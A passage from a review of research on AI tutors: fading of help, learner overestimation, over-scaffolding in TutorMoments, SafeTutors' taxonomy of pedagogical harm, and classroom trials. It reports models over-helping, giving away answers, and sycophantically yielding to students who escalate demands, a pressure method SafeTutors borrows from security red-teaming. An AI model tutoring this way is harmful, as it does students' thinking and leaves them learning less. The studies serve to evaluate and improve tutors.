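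The surrender rates of 59.5% and 6.1% do not measure quite the same thing. For the tutor that answered on request, surrender meant producing a complete program. For the other two, it meant triggering a safety rule that releases the answer when a learner gives up or has gone through too many rounds of help. The contingent tutor wrote about as many complete programs in the chat as the tutor that answered on request (0.89 per session against 0.84), though Hou and colleagues would reply that the learner had to settle the important decisions before it did so. Still, comparing 6.1% with 16.0% is fairer, because both of those tutors used the same safety rule.

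The researchers did not measure retention. Every participant used all three tutors in one session, and the analysis includes only people who eventually passed every task. The experiment can't show whether contingent fading helped anyone write a program alone a week later.

### Students who don't answer the question

The contingent shift rule assumes that the tutor can tell when a learner has succeeded, but in conversation, learners often don't answer the tutor's question. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) argues that tests of AI tutors overlook this because they score the chatbot's side of the conversation and assume that the student converses with it towards a shared goal.

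CoMeT's contingent tutor lowered its help 551 times. Hou and colleagues coded 515 of these episodes and found that only 282 followed an answer to the tutor's question. They then looked at the decisions still open when the tutor lowered its help and counted how many it later had to concede. They treated a concession as a sign that the tutor had withdrawn help wrongly.

| What the learner did before help went down | Decisions still open | Later conceded |
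|---|---|---|
| Explained the decision | 669 | 30.3% |
| Pasted a plan, program or result | 332 | 25.9% |
| Said they had finished or understood | 49 | 20.4% |
| Asked the tutor to decide or build | 86 | 33.7% |
| Wrote about a different decision | 20 | 65.0% |
| Wrote about the website's controls | 51 | 54.9% |

Overall, the tutor later conceded 28.8% of open decisions when the reply had addressed them and 40.3% when it hadn't. The researchers conclude that a tutor can safely fade if the reply is about the right decision, however little it says.

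That conclusion depends on very few cases. The 40.3% covers 72 open decisions, including the 20 where the learner wrote about a different decision. The paper's totals imply that, without those 20, the tutor conceded 16 of the remaining 52, or 31%, barely above 28.8%. A long reply about the wrong decision seems to be a warning sign, but the evidence for a general rule is weak.

The measure is also indirect. It covers every decision still open when help decreased, on average more than two per episode, not just the one under discussion. A concession also requires further rounds of unused help, so a learner who says "it's fine" and stops talking to the tutor may never reach one, however confused they are.

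If a tutor asks the student in the bracket exercise which terms the 3 multiplies and the student replies "it's fine", the original rule doesn't count this as a success, because the student hasn't answered. Hou and colleagues found the lowest concession rate after replies of this kind (ten of 49 decisions). Their published example is a learner reporting that all three test cases had run and the output matched. The website ran and checked programs automatically, so there was often evidence for such a claim. In an ordinary chat, "it's fine" might mean that the student has understood, is embarrassed or wants to stop.

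Work that a student pastes into the chat is better evidence of understanding. If the student replies only with 6x + 12 − 2 = 16, algebra software can confirm that the line is right, but the tutor can't tell whether the student understood the correction, copied the line from a friend or got it from another chatbot.

This matters more for later learning than for finishing the task. In the German geometry experiment, Otieno and colleagues found that mistakes in naming the principle behind an answer predicted later test scores better than mistakes in the answers themselves, even though naming a principle is only a shallow form of explanation. For problems like those in the lesson, the correlations with immediate test scores were −0.65 for mistakes in naming principles and −0.34 for mistakes in answers. After a week they were −0.41 and −0.16. CoMeT found that the depth of a reply makes little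 difference, but that finding concerns progress within a task and may not apply to what students remember.

The tutor could give either student a similar exercise with slightly less help, and restore the help at once if the student fails. The adaptive version in the circuits lesson worked much like this, since it gave the student one more step to do and checked the result. The tutor then relies much less on the student's claim to understand, and a wrong guess by the tutor leads to only one failed step. "It's fine" becomes a serious problem mainly when the tutor ends the topic there.

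### The gap between overestimation and premature fading

Researchers have measured general-purpose language models overestimating learners, but they have only inferred from this that the models would withdraw support too early. In the chemistry study by Borchers and colleagues, for example, GPT-4.1 did not tutor anyone, so it had no support to withdraw.

No published study appears to have followed the whole sequence in live tutoring: a language model overestimates a student and so gives less help, and the student then can't manage and learns less. CoMeT, by Hou and colleagues, comes closest. It recorded when the tutor lowered its help and whether the tutor later had to concede, but it did not ask the model to estimate the learner's chance of success and had no later test. The circuits experiment connects the withdrawal of help with test scores, but help was withdrawn on a fixed schedule,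 not because of a mistaken estimate.

Records of tutoring conversations often can't supply the missing evidence on fading. *Representation Learning to Study Temporal Dynamics in Tutorial Scaffolding* (2026) examines how help changes while a student works on a problem. Its data don't identify individual students, so the study couldn't follow anyone from one problem to the next, where much fading takes place. It also left the effect on learning for future work.

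The inference is reasonable for a hybrid tutor with a fixed mastery threshold, because the calculation above shows how misread answers would cause the tutor to stop helping. It is weaker for an ordinary chatbot, which might overestimate every student and still explain everything. A chatbot makes numerical predictions about a student only when a researcher asks for them, and nobody has shown that these predictions affect how much it explains.

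An experiment could test whether overestimating students causes a tutor to withdraw help too early. Researchers could record the model's estimate of the student before each reply, note how much help the reply gives, and have the student try the next step alone. They could also give the tutor accurate estimates for a random half of the students and inflated estimates for the rest. If the inflated estimates didn't reduce the help, overestimation would not be causing premature fading in that tutor. If they did, a delayed test without the tutor would show how much learning was lost. Hou and colleagues propose such a test as the next step for CoMeT.

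## Matching difficulty and help to the student

Fading concerns how help changes over time, but a tutor also has to choose the level of each reply and how much help to give in it. The level is the knowledge and vocabulary a student needs to understand the reply, and the amount of help is the share of the thinking the tutor does for the student. A tutor can give away a whole solution in simple language, or ask an open question that only a mathematician would understand, so choosing one well doesn't guarantee choosing the other well.

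Suppose the student who wrote 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 believes that the 3 in 3(2x + 4) applies only to the 2x. The student can multiply, and can solve the equation once the bracket is gone. Each of these replies makes one mistake:

| Tutor's reply | Mistake |
|---|---|
| "Multiplication distributes over addition in any ring. What does that imply here?" | Too advanced |
| "Let's practise multiplying first. What is 3 × 4?" | Too easy |
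| "The 3 multiplies both terms, so 6x + 12 − 2 = 16, then 6x = 6 and x = 1." | Too much help |
| "That line is wrong. Try again." | Too little help |

A better reply would ask the student to write out three lots of 2x + 4 as an addition. The student can do this alone, and the result contains three 4s.

Mistakes can also occur together, as in a full solution in the language of rings, which would be too advanced and give too much help. A tutor that overestimates students is likely to give the first and last replies in the table, while one that tends to help too much will give the third.

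### The assistance dilemma and expertise reversal

In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study intelligent tutoring systems, used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding when to help a student. Help saves a student from wasting time and repeating errors, but it can also remove the thinking that the student would have learned from. After reviewing experiments with such systems, they concluded that finding the right balance between giving and withholding help was still a fundamental open problem.

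Which kind of help works depends partly on what the student already knows. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003), in *The expertise reversal effect*, reviewed studies in which techniques that worked very well with beginners stopped helping more experienced learners and sometimes harmed their learning. The techniques were designed to reduce the load on working memory. A worked solution, for example, saves a beginner from keeping the goal, the rules and several half-finished steps in mind at once. Someone who knows the procedure doesn't need that relief and has to spend attention reading steps they could have done themselves.

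A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a summary for teachers, students with little prior knowledge learned 0.51 standard deviations more from high-support teaching, while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned 0.43 standard deviations less from it. The two effects are similar in size, so always giving more help is not a safe default for a tutor.

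The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies covered primary schools. The figures compare whole ways of teaching, so they don't measure how much one unnecessary hint harms learning. Prior knowledge also varies by degree, and the research has not established a test score above which help starts to do harm.

### Explanations at the wrong level

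Researchers can test how well a model adjusts difficulty by asking it to explain the same thing to different readers. *ELI-Why* (2025) had GPT-4 answer "why" questions for people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. The explanations matched the intended level only half the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Explanations for more educated readers were longer and used more complex words, but their readability scores often overlapped with those for less educated readers. The 50% match rate suggests that GPT-4 adjusts difficulty poorly, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 generally aims too high, because a mismatched explanation can be too hard or too easy.

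*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) tested whether a model adapted to learners by comparing its explanations before and after they said they didn't understand. It measured reading difficulty with the Gunning Fog index, which is based on sentence length and the share of long words. After learners signalled confusion, the explanations became 38% harder on Quarto, a board game, but about 15% easier on sleep and 14% easier on black holes. Only 14 conversations contained such a signal, and the results varied widely within each topic. They show that asking for a clearer explanation may not produce an easier one, but not how often it fails to.

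Readability formulas also miss part of what makes an explanation advanced. The word "ring" in the first tutor reply above is short, so it would hardly affect the score, but most school students wouldn't know what it means in mathematics.

In *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors*, Barlog, Craig and Peng (2026) wrote 30 scenarios for a beginners' Python course and gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, along with a description of what the student already knew. A program searched each reply for 85 programming concepts and checked whether each one appeared after its prerequisites. On average, about 45% of these checks failed.

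The program checked only the order in which concepts first appeared in the reply. A reply that mentioned list comprehensions before loops would fail even if the student had learned loops weeks earlier. That figure is therefore weak evidence that the replies were too advanced for the student.

The study is more useful for showing how difficulty and help can affect each other. Barlog and colleagues sent 62 weak replies back to the chatbots with feedback that listed their faults and could ask for worked examples, smaller steps and questions to check understanding. The new replies' average scaffolding score rose from 0.07 to 0.35 out of 1, but their score for putting concepts in order fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.55. Extra examples can introduce extra concepts, so a developer who asks a model for more support may also get a more advanced reply.

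Together, these studies show that models have uneven control over the level of their explanations, but not that the explanations are usually too advanced.

### TutorMoments

The evidence on the amount of help is stronger and points more clearly in one direction. *When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues) introduces TutorMoments, a 2026 test based on real online maths tutoring. Experienced maths teachers read transcripts of sessions with American students in grades 2 to 7. They marked moments when the tutor should have made the task more accessible or more demanding, and explained why. One note describes a student who starts a new problem and says they can probably do it without help, but the tutor leads them through every step anyway.

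The test uses 520 moments from tutoring transcripts. Half the moments call for support and half for challenge, which can mean asking the student to justify an answer, setting a harder problem or letting the student work alone. At each moment, a language model took over as tutor and wrote three replies, alternating with two messages from a simulated student. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the tutor had supported, challenged or over-scaffolded the student.

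The study tested seven models on every moment twice, with different prompts. The plain prompt told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The other described the trade-off between too much and too little support, and told the model to scaffold when the content was hard for the student and push when the student had mastered the basics.

Each table cell shows the figure for the plain prompt first, then the figure for the trade-off prompt. Challenge and support count as appropriate only if the tutor didn't also over-scaffold.

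| Tutor | Appropriate challenge when ready | Appropriate support when needed | Over-scaffolding, all moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21%, 83% | 62%, 86% | 54%, 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8%, 79% | 57%, 83% | 56%, 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9%, 49% | 48%, 71% | 62%, 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22%, 71% | 73%, 90% | 45%, 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16%, 65% | 72%, 88% | 40%, 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5%, 53% | 27%, 77% | 83%, 33% |
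| GPT-5.4 mini | 2%, 40% | 18%, 74% | 81%, 40% |
| Human tutors | 18% | 46% | 50% |

With the plain prompt, the models gave appropriate challenge in only 2% to 22% of cases where the student was ready for it, mainly because they over-scaffolded. Based on the three scores together, GPT-5.5 over-scaffolded in at least 240 of the 260 moments that called for challenge. Gemini 3.5 Flash over-scaffolded least, but still did so in more than half of them.

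GPT-5.5 gave too little help much less often. By the same calculation, it failed to support the student in at most eight of the 260 moments that called for support, not counting those in which it helped too much. This upper limit is higher for other models, but all of them gave too much help more often than too little.

The trade-off prompt raised appropriate challenge to between 40% and 83%. Part of this gain may come from telling the models what the test rewards. The scoring also doesn't penalise a tutor for supporting and challenging in the same replay, so a tutor that always did a little of both could score well without adapting to individual students.

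Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how much each tutor's mix of moves changed between moments when the student was struggling and moments when the student was ready for a challenge. A score of 0 means no change, and the human tutors scored about 0.18. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 0.05, so it responded in nearly the same way in both cases. The trade-off prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from about 0.14 to above 0.3, which suggests that it adapted to the student. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 0.18 with both prompts, although the trade-off prompt quadrupled its rate of appropriate challenge. It may have asked for more reasoning in every situation.

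### How far to trust these scores

The automated scoring is weakest at detecting challenges. When Zhang and colleagues compared it with teachers' notes on human tutors, it found only 55% of the challenges the teachers described, and 76% of the challenges it reported were in the notes. If it made the same errors with language models, the true number of challenges would be about a third higher than the scoring reports, and the plain-prompt rates would still be low.

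Over-scaffolding is partly a matter of opinion. At least one teacher had noted it in 72% of the moments the scorer flagged, but two or more had in only 36%. When several teachers judged whether a moment called for support or challenge, they all agreed about two-thirds of the time. The highest rates, such as GPT-5.5's 83%, are too high to dismiss as differences of opinion, but small gaps between models mean little. Claude Opus 4.8 also judged its own replies, and another Claude model played the students.

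These simulated students learned unnaturally well in early trials, like those in the studies described earlier. A student who understands too quickly could make the tutor's second and third replies look more excessive than they would with a real child. The first reply doesn't have this problem because it responds to a real conversation.

The human tutors' scores are not a fair measure of ordinary human tutoring. The tutors were trained volunteers and college students, and the researchers had asked the teachers to flag ineffective moments. Many moments are therefore in the sample because a human tutor made a mistake, while none were chosen for the models' mistakes. Some models scored above the human tutors even with the plain prompt, but this doesn't show that they would tutor better over a whole session.

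### Replies that barely changed

TutorMoments compares how a model treats different students. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025), whose experiment was described earlier, instead kept the student the same and removed information about them. The scenarios came from ten children who practised algebra in a tutoring system called Lynnette while a parent helped. The models had to suggest messages for the parent to send.

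Only one of the 15 comparisons (five for each model) showed a statistically significant change. It occurred when the prompt for Llama 3 70B left out the child's incorrect steps. The same omission produced no significant change for GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3 8B.

However, the test could easily miss a change. It counted a change only if a reply differed from its counterpart in the altered scenario more than two replies picked at random from all the scenarios differed from each other. Two replies about the same equation will usually be more alike than replies about different equations, and in 12 of the 15 comparisons they were. Removing a hint could therefore alter every reply a little and still count as no change. In some scenarios the child may not have asked for a hint, so there would have been nothing to remove. The child's conversation with the parent also stayed in every version.

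In the experiment, the problem and the conversation shaped the replies more than the system's hints, suggested next step or list of skills did, though these may still have had some influence. The test was very strict, so Llama 3 70B probably did respond to the child's errors.

Borchers and Shou also rated the suggestions with a trained classifier that gave higher scores to messages that praised effort and corrected errors indirectly. In replies to errors, Llama 3 8B scored highest at 68%, followed by GPT-4o at 55% and Llama 3 70B at 47%, though the margins of error overlap. The researchers describe GPT-4o as too direct.

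Indirect help isn't always better. In one of the paper's examples, a child is stuck on 4x − 2 = 6, has looked at several hints and has asked for help. Llama 3 8B generates the reply "Tell me what you think you should do next to solve for x," while GPT-4o generates a reminder that adding or subtracting can cancel a constant. GPT-4o's reply is better because, by the contingent shift rule, a child who is still stuck after several hints needs more help. A measure that always scores indirect help higher would not detect a tutor that helps too little.

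Teachers who review feedback before students see it could correct how much help it gives. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, studied 1,349 drafts that language models wrote for 117 teachers. The teachers sent 78% of the drafts unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited one. When they did edit, they cut the average draft from 48 words to 41 and often replaced an explanation with a brief correction. These edits may not reduce the help, because a brief correction can give the student the right answer. The study suggests that most students will get roughly the amount of help in the model's draft.

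### Overestimating students but helping too much

GPT-4.1 overestimated students by a wide margin in the chemistry study, and Llama 3.3 70B did so on the ASSISTments records. With a plain prompt, however, all seven models in TutorMoments erred mainly by helping too much, which is a serious objection to the argument that overestimation leads general-purpose models to withdraw support too early.

The two findings may conflict only because the tasks differ. In the chemistry study, models had to give a probability about university students, who failed most of the steps. In TutorMoments, models had to write messages to children, half of whom were ready for something harder. No model appears in both studies. Part of the overestimate in the chemistry study also seemed to come from turning a judgement into a number. Nobody has yet shown that a model overestimates a student and then gives the same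 student too much help.

If the conflict is real, training for helpfulness could explain it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between answers, and people who want a task done tend to prefer a complete answer. A model could then expect a student to succeed and still explain everything. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation but didn't test it. Their results give it some support, because the trade-off prompt added no facts about the student but reduced GPT-5.5's over-scaffolding from 83% to 33%. The model could evidently give less help but didn't by default. However, over-scaffolding rates with the plain prompt ranged from 40% to 83%, so general training for helpfulness doesn't lead to one fixed amount of help.

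Alternatively, the model may not consult any estimate of the student when it decides how much to help. Hooshyar and colleagues argue that language models don't build or maintain an explicit learner model, so there may be nothing to consult unless someone asks for a prediction. GPT-5.5's nearly identical treatment of struggling and ready students fits this view, as do the small changes that Borchers and Shou found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits it less well, because it treated the two groups very differently when given the trade-off prompt. It must therefore have been able to tell them apart to some extent from the transcript. Perhaps models can judge whether a student is ready but don't use that judgement unless they are told to. Training for helpfulness could produce this habit, in which case both explanations would be right.

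Overestimating a student might also make a model's replies too advanced without changing how much help they give. The model could explain everything in terms the student doesn't understand. This explanation would resolve the conflict, but the studies of level give it little support, since they found replies that were too simple as well as too advanced.

For a plain chatbot, too much help currently looks like a greater risk than ending support too early. Overestimating the student is still a concern for a hybrid tutor with a mastery threshold.

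It may also apply to a chatbot whose developer has corrected the over-helping. A model told to challenge students who are ready has to judge who is ready, and overestimating a student could then do more damage. TutorMoments shows little sign of this, since the trade-off prompt increased appropriate support as well as appropriate challenge. But its support score measures only whether the tutor scaffolded without overdoing it, so it can't detect scaffolding that was too slight to work.

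A variant of the experiment suggested for fading could separate these explanations. It could use records from a step-by-step system such as Lynnette, which show whether the student got the next step right, instead of live students. Researchers would compare the model's estimates of each student's chance of success with the help it gives that student, then repeat the tutoring with a prompt that gives the chance as 90% or 30%. They would also run the test on a version of the model from before its training on human preferences.

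| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The tasks differ | The model doesn't both overestimate and over-help these students |
| The model doesn't consult its estimate | Its help is unrelated to its own estimates, but changes when the prompt gives a figure |
| Training for helpfulness determines the amount of help | It explains nearly everything even when the prompt says 90%, and the earlier version explains less |
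| Overestimation affects only the level | At 90% its replies are more advanced but give just as much help |

The comparison with the earlier version would be the hardest, because models without this training often converse badly. Researchers could first train that version on ordinary dialogues without rewarding complete answers. The other comparisons need only changes to the prompt, so any team with suitable student records could run them on a commercial chatbot.

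## Pedagogical harm across a conversation

A tutor can help too much without writing anything false or offensive. In *SafeTutors*, a test of AI tutors, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and asks, "Is x = 2?" A good tutor would suggest putting 2 into the equation. The student would get 11 instead of 20, find the mistake, and learn a way to check the next answer. Another tutor replies that x is 5 and shows every step. Hazra and colleagues class this reply as unsafe, although it is correct and clear.

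### What counts as pedagogical harm

A reader can usually recognise toxic content from the text alone, and can check a factual error against a textbook. Pedagogical harm, the damage that a tutor's conduct does to learning, is harder to spot because it depends on what the student could have done and what the task was for. A student who is given the full derivation of x = 5 loses some practice if the lesson is about solving equations. A physics student who needs the value of x to finish a longer problem may lose nothing. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a paper on AI assistants, makes a similar distinction. Handing part of a task to a tool isn't harmful in itself, but it can be harmful when the student hands over the thinking that the task was meant to develop.

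Harm is harder to distinguish from mere ineffectiveness, which leaves students about where they would have been without the tutor rather than worse off. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) analysed records from two learning platforms and found that 26.5% of interactions on one, and 3.1% on the other, showed engagement without a gain in mastery. Those interactions may have wasted students' time, but the figures aren't evidence that anyone lost mastery.

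Olukola and Rahimi also use "pedagogical safety" in a narrower, formal sense. Their software can't present a concept until the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite passes a threshold. They prove that it never breaks this rule, but the proof covers only estimated mastery. If the learner model overestimates the student, the software can follow the rule and still set work that is too advanced.

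### Whether bad teaching is a safety problem

A serious objection to the term "pedagogical harm" is that it can be too broad. Teachers give away answers every day, and few people would call their classrooms unsafe. If every reply that could have been more instructive counts as harm, a school that reads about a "harm rate" of 70% can't tell whether a chatbot encouraged self-harm or explained an equation too readily.

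The law has also been reluctant to treat poor teaching as an injury. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), an 18-year-old alleged that his school had let him graduate even though he couldn't read at the level the law required. A California appeal court held that people can't sue public schools for inadequate education in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence. The decision depended on whether the school owed the student a duty of care. The two sides didn't argue about whether he had adequately alleged an injury, so the ruling doesn't show that bad teaching is harmless. A later court pointed to uncertainty about the cause and nature of the damage in such cases.

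Those who use the word "safety" reply that a teacher who habitually gives away answers affects a few classes, whereas a chatbot that does so by default affects everyone who uses it for homework. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) cite estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI. They argue that safety research neglects the loss of skills partly because the damage is hard to identify early. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on cognitive and mental health and none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that use other terms, but different wording is unlikely to fully explain a gap this large.

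The student may not notice the damage either. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites evidence that fluent help can make learners feel they have learned more, even when they have done less of the thinking. Children are probably less able than adults to judge how much they have learned, and they are still acquiring the skills at risk.

These points explain why pedagogical harm would matter, but they do not show that a particular reply causes it. Scale also multiplies a tutor's benefits. Whether to call pedagogical harm a safety problem therefore depends on whether students end up worse off, which only trials can establish.

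Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that AI safety should cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, not only research on catastrophes. Their definition excludes work that aims to promote human flourishing, which is a sensible place to draw the line. On this view, a tutor that sets students back is a safety problem, but one that merely could be better is not. Hazra and colleagues also include promoting "authentic learning" in their definition of tutor safety. The objection counts against that part of their definition, but not against the idea of pedagogical harm.

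At least one government has already adopted the wider usage. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for England, tells developers to make every effort to reduce the risk of "long-term developmental harm to learners". The standards call for products to start with hints and to show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. They may be more lenient than SafeTutors in the example above, since "Is x = 2?" could count as an attempt, but they would still call for a hint first.

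### How SafeTutors works

SafeTutors divides harm into 11 kinds and 48 sub-risks. Several kinds concern the student's thinking. For example, the tutor may do the reasoning or leave the student no reason to check an answer or question a claim. Others cover motivation, habits of asking for help, honest authorship, and how well the help fits the student and the course. One covers factual error, and another the student's relationship with the tutor. Overly complex explanations, which might result from overestimating the student, are a small part of the list.

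Hazra and colleagues started with about 500 problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They turned these into student messages that invited a particular kind of bad tutoring, and used GPT-5.2 to remove any that didn't seem risky enough. Human annotators checked samples. The final set had 3,135 single exchanges and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns, in which the student gradually pushed harder for poor tutoring.

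The researchers tested one commercial model, GPT-5-mini, and ten open models from the Phi, Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Yi families, with between 3.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Three other models judged the replies by majority vote.

Most kinds of harm were common even in single exchanges, with rates often between 60% and 90% for the open models. GPT-5-mini did better. The paper says that every model exceeded 60% on at least five kinds of harm in single exchanges, but its table shows GPT-5-mini exceeding 60% on at most three in any subject. GPT-5-mini's advantage largely disappeared in conversations. In physics, for example, its rate of harm to motivation rose from 33% to 98%.

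### Larger models

Hazra and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably safer. They report that in single exchanges, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did better than the 7-billion-parameter version on 17 of 33 combinations of subject and harm, and worse on 14. However, the rates in their table show the larger model doing better on 22 and worse on 10.

In conversations, the largest Qwen did better on 32 of the 33 combinations and tied on the other. But results didn't improve steadily with size, as the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion one on 30 of the 33. Size may still make a difference, but it seems a poor guide when choosing between two models. Even the largest Qwen had high failure rates, including 88% to 94% in mathematics for doing the student's thinking and for discouraging self-checking.

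### From 17.7% to 77.8%

The paper's best-known result is that "pedagogical failures" rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in conversations. These figures don't measure bad teaching in general. They cover only one of the 11 kinds of harm, the student's relationship with the tutor, which the paper divides into excessive trust in the tutor, dependence on it and emotional attachment to it. Averaged over all 11 kinds, harm rose by only 6 points in physics and chemistry and by 11 in mathematics.

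The scoring alone could also produce most of the rise. A conversation counts as a failure if the risk appears at any point. If each reply has a 17.7% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.823⁵, or 62%, in five replies and 79% in eight. A tutor that never got worse during a conversation could therefore come close to the reported 77.8%.

The same calculation gives very different results for other kinds of harm:

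| Kind of harm | Single exchanges | Expected in 5–8 replies if nothing changes | Reported in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the tutor, average | 17.7% | 62–79% | 77.8% |
| Relationship with the tutor, GPT-5-mini in physics | 8.7% | 37–52% | 92.9% |
| Tutor does the thinking, average in mathematics | 72.6% | over 99% | 87.3% |
| Factual error, average | 60.5% | over 99% | 11.9% |

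GPT-5-mini's rate rose more than repetition would explain, though this figure comes from at most a few dozen conversations. The last row is the most surprising, because a longer conversation gives a tutor more chances to make a factual error. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the extra context kept models closer to the facts, but the scoring is at least as likely an explanation. For single exchanges, the judges' instructions listed faults such as failing to ask a diagnostic question, whichever risk was being tested, so a reply with no false statements could have counted as a factual failure. The two sets also used different student messages. For both reasons, comparing them doesn't cleanly measure the effect of conversation length.

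### Why tutoring might get worse over several turns

There are still good reasons to expect some decline. A tutor can't take back an answer. If it reveals that x = 5 in its second reply, the student has lost the chance to work this out, however good the third reply is. The student may also learn to keep asking until the tutor gives the solution, which a sycophantic model is likely to do.

Training for helpfulness, which may cause over-helping, may also add to this problem. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), a paper on training AI tutors, points out that such training usually rewards single replies, but the benefit of withholding an answer in tutoring comes later. A model that gives the best reply at each turn can therefore still teach badly over the whole conversation.

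Models also handle information less well when it arrives in pieces. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance fell by an average of 39% when users revealed the details over several turns. Once the models went wrong, they tended not to recover. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes how a detail that a model invents in one reply can carry over into later ones and lead to a wrong answer. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, report that even leading models still do worse when information arrives in pieces, although extra training removed most of this weakness in small models.

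Tutors also usually learn about a student a piece at a time. A model that first assumes the student in the bracket exercise was just careless might keep building on that guess. But these experiments measured whether models completed tasks correctly, so applying the results to teaching is an inference.

*MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of maths tutoring, provides more direct evidence because it scored GPT-5's second and third replies separately. GPT-5's score for limiting how much of the solution it revealed fell from 0.18 to 0.09, while its score for understanding the student's problem rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Because the scores are for individual replies, the any-point rule can't explain the drop. This comparison covers only one model and two turns, but it fits the earlier evidence that models can understand a student's difficulty and still help too much.

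### Failure rates under pressure

The SafeTutors percentages measure how often models failed when the student's messages were written to make them fail. They don't measure how often tutoring goes wrong in ordinary use, where many students ask one question and leave, and some want to work the problem out themselves. The gradual escalation in the messages comes from security research, where testers use it to get forbidden content out of a model. It is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, and real students do press for answers, but SafeTutors doesn't estimate how many do so or for how long.

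The scoring is also strict. Under one of the 48 definitions, a tutor fails if it gives information or a hint without making the student recall something. Llama 3.1 70B revealed the answer or a key step in only about 15% of single exchanges, yet the judges found that it harmed the student's thinking in nearly 80%. Many of the harms the judges counted must therefore have been milder than giving away the solution.

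Hazra and colleagues also report that the students showed signs of learning during the conversations in only 5.5% to 13% of cases. This is weak evidence of how well the tutors taught, because the researchers wrote the students' messages in advance, so the messages couldn't reflect anything the students had learned from a tutor's reply.

However, over-helping doesn't depend on this kind of pressure. Models given a plain prompt often helped too much on the TutorMoments transcripts, even though Zhang and colleagues didn't specifically choose transcripts in which students demanded answers.

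A supervised trial in five British schools found a different problem, poor pacing. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a model fine-tuned to teach, before students saw them. They found no harmful content and five factual errors, and approved 76.4% of the messages with at most a tiny change. They didn't use the SafeTutors definitions, so they could have approved replies that count as harmful under those definitions. When the tutors edited a message, their most common reason (44.3% of edits) was to change the pace, often because LearnLM was still asking questions after the student had lost patience.

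## Effects on learning: what trials with students found

A student who copies a chatbot's solution to 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 hands in a correct answer, but may still multiply only the first term in the bracket when tested without the chatbot a week later. Researchers distinguish performance, which is how well students do with help, from learning, which is what they can later do alone. Performance can't show learning, because it includes the tutor's work as well as the student's.

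Timing matters too. A test straight after practice partly measures what students still have fresh in mind, so a delayed test is better evidence.

Better performance with AI tools often does not mean more learning. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed a collection of more than 800 papers (as of October 2025) and found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. In those 20, students did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed when they worked without it.

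Even a good test of learning can't show why a tutor helped or harmed students. The tutor may have misjudged them, as critics of general-purpose models fear, or given answers away. The students may have ignored it, or their teachers may have adapted the course to it. Few trials separate these causes, though a trial's details often make one more likely.

Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, which measure how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

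### A plain and a guarded tutor in Turkey

The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers divided nearly 1,000 students into three groups for four 90-minute maths sessions. The sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students practised with whatever help their group had, then took an exam without help.

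One group practised with textbooks and notes. The second had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT with an instruction to act as a maths tutor. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model. Its instructions included material from teachers and told it to give students hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

| Group | Practice grades, against the textbook group | Exam grades, against the textbook group |
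|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

GPT Base set students back, and GPT Tutor left them no better off than a textbook did, though a school that looked only at practice would have judged both tutors a great success. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", so the harm came mainly from its giving them answers. The trial offers no evidence that either tutor overestimated any student.

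The practice grades do show a different way that a learner model could overestimate students. If it had counted those grades as the students' own work, it would have rated both GPT groups far above the textbook group. A better language model would not fix this, because the system would have to separate the answers students gave alone from those they gave with help.

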